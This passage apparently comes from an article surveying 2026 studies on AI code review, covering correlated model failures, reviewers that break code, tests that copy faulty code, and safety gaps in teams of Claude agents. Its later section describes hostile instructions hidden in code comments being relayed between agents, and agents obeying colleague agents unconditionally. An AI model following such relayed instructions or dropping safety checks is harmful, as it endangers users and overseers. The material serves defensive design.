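Claude scored higher on code, and GPT-5.4 scored higher on tutorials. Song's score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. On code, a fresh Claude session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 at most 37.2%. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored up to 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance, but they suggest that the shop might gain more from using a second company's model on its help page than on its code. Asking Claude for another review in the same session was a poor substitute for either, and scored significantly lower overall than a fresh session.

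Models also make the same mistakes as each other when they write code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 students independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The students' programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, and so did the agents'. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two of the agents' 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

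Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The drop is this large partly because a single program caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average before voting was 173. Voting protected well against one very bad program but much less against the common geometry mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a second opinion would be most useful. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional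 solution. A team that gives one model two reviewer roles may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Majority voting favours mistakes that many models share. An alternative is to choose answers for their diversity. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which this recovered, in the best case, 95% of the gain possible with independent models. A review hook would still need some way to tell whether an unusual answer is correct.

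### When a reviewer makes the code worse

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's and their own solutions to 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final program, either the original or a corrected version. This table shows how many of the final programs passed all the hidden tests:

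| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 of Claude's and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed. Only 10 of Claude's original programs were faulty, while 106 worked, so any reviewer would have found it hard to increase the number of working programs.

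Some of the improvement in GPT-5.5's programs had little to do with finding bugs. In one repair, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading the code. The requirement to submit a program may also have encouraged unnecessary rewriting. A reviewer that only comments can't break the code directly. If a team lets its reviewer make changes, it can run the tests before accepting them.

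People often use a second company's model because they worry that models favour their own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's in 75.2% of cases. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same problems, preferred Claude's solution about 64% of the time, so most of Haiku's choices probably reflected a real difference in quality or style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies of self-preference often overlooked the possibility that a strong model is right to choose its own answer.

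Much of Haiku's remaining preference was for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring (a description at the start of a function), Haiku chose it 84% of the time. Once the researchers standardised the code's appearance, no model showed a significant preference for its own work. A neat description may therefore make faulty code look better to a reviewer, whichever model wrote it.

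### Tests written after faulty code

Developers often ask the agent that wrote a function to write its tests as well. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied what happens when that function is wrong. It tested Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on three collections of Python exercises.

Each model wrote ten solutions per exercise. The researchers discarded the correct solutions and those that failed more than half of the existing tests, then kept the one with the least obvious fault. The model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version.

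Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

The study didn't count how many tests had the same wrong expected result as the code. The 86% of faults that went undetected doesn't give that number, because some tests never reached the faulty behaviour. However, tests written from the description detected more faults even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. This is probably because their expected results were more often correct, which fits the idea that a model copies the code's mistake into the test.

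Giving the models the task description along with the code barely helped. Asking them to summarise the code, reason step by step or check their own tests didn't help much either. On one collection, models given only a deliberately vague description scored 11 to 14 points higher than models given the code and the full description.

Still, 25% is a low detection rate. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, and a model that misreads a task while coding may misread it again while testing. A different model might do better, but Konstantinou and colleagues didn't try one. In the shop's pipeline, a separate agent could write the tests from the request before the coder starts. That agent would need the function's name and inputs, but not its code. The coder could run the tests but shouldn't be able to change the expected results.

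### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Reviewers can also miss a problem because each agent considers it someone else's job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

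The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A model that read the transcripts found that teams were less likely to run the complete program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, although this analysis can't prove that they caused it.

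Mutual review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other and a manager who approved everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but the gap remained. A safety lead was more effective. This was one of the coders, with responsibility for the complete program and permission to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of sepsis cases caught by the ordinary team:

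| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54 | +16 | −3 |
| Written safety specification | +54 | +16 | +7 |
| Safety lead | +79 | +23 | +38 |
| Safety lead and specification | +84 | +29 | +36 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +59 | +36 | +35 |

Teams with both a lead and a specification were the most reliable. Catching more cases doesn't always make a program better, because a program can catch every case by treating every patient. The teams that beat the single agent had accepted higher costs and hadn't necessarily written better programs.

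The second software task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap was smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest. A model's result on one task is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another. On average, a safety lead added 1.5 points, a specification added 5.3 and both together added 8.5, while using a single agent added 12.4. Differences in testing and fixing explained 16% of this gap, so diffusion of responsibility is a weaker explanation here.

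The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than the single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower on a seven-point scale. The other models had smaller gaps. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to teams of other companies' models.

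In the shop, a lead agent could place a test order with a discount code after all the parts are finished. But an attacker would want that agent to have permission to change any file, and such broad permission conflicts with CapScope's approach of giving each agent only the access its job needs. The shop could instead let the lead run everything and block the merge, while the coders make the repairs. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but they found that requiring coders to report problems to the manager wasn't enough by itself.

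### Hostile instructions passed between agents

A stranger can hide an instruction in a code comment. Even if the reviewing agent doesn't obey the instruction, it may quote it in its report. An agent with permission to edit files then receives the instruction as part of the reviewing agent's findings. Direct measurements of how often agents follow such relayed instructions are hard to find.

The closest results come from MAS-FIRE, a set of tests summarised in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). The tests introduce 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems by changing prompts, replies or the routing of messages. In one, an agent is told to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. With this fault, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly.

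These scores don't measure how often an attack would spread, because the agent in the experiment was told not to question its colleague. The system's structure also mattered. Simple chains were very fragile, while systems in which agents revised their work over several rounds scored 79% to 91%.

CapScope's separate permissions come closest to a defence with measured results, since they limited an agent even when hostile text arrived in test output. Teams can also restrict what agents send each other. A reviewer could report only the file, the line and an input that makes the code fail, which leaves no room for a paragraph of hostile text. The fixing agent may still read the original comment when it opens the file, so it needs limited permissions too.

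The reviewer's explanation of a bug is often wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, when GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty code, it described the symptom correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71%. Giving the fixing agent a failing input instead of the explanation would let it look for the cause itself.

### What other checks cost

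Compilers, tests, static analysis and people have different weaknesses from a second model, so they may catch some of what two models both miss.

| Check | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Computing time, usually little | Code that builds but does the wrong thing |
| Static analysis | Computing time, and people's time for false alarms | Problems that no rule describes |
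| Tests from the specification | Writing them once and keeping them up to date | Untested cases and mistakes in the specification |
| Second model | A fraction of a cent to 25 cents per review in two studies | Defects that both models miss |
| Person | Working time, and often a wait of hours to a day | Problems in code they don't read closely |

The lower prices for a second model come from *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), where a review cost $0.003 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $0.010 with Sonnet 4.6. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, where the reviewer submitted a complete program, a review added $0.12 to $0.25 and 29 to 74 seconds. These prices exclude the time people spend on false alarms. The waiting time for a human review comes from Kamalı and colleagues, who report that pull request reviews generally took that long before AI tools became common.

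Kumar and colleagues tested five models on 150 code changes, and in 19 of them no model found anything. Four of the models found none of the performance problems, such as a program that queries the database again for every item in a list. The researchers recommend static analysis for these problems because a tool can search for the pattern directly, but they didn't measure how well this works. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes an AI review tool.

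The missile-defence experiment shows both the value and the limits of simple checks. Twelve of the 69 attempts produced no program. Running the remaining 57 on 200 random test cases eliminated five that crashed and four that gave wrong answers. But 21 of the 48 programs that passed failed on some of the million later inputs. The worst three-program votes failed on 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A tester who understood the geometry could have exposed the circle mistake with one deliberate test of three points almost in a line.

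*The Specification as Quality Gate* argues for checks like these because they have a fixed standard of correctness, whereas a model that judges code against a written description can miss defects and reject good code. But that standard depends on the specification being complete and correct, and the shop's request doesn't mention a time zone.

A person who knows the shop can supply the missing detail, though people aren't fully independent of each other either, as the 1986 students showed. The shop could save that person's time by asking them to read the expected results in the tests before anyone writes the code. For the discount codes, that might be ten lines, each with a discount code, a local time and whether the discount should still apply.
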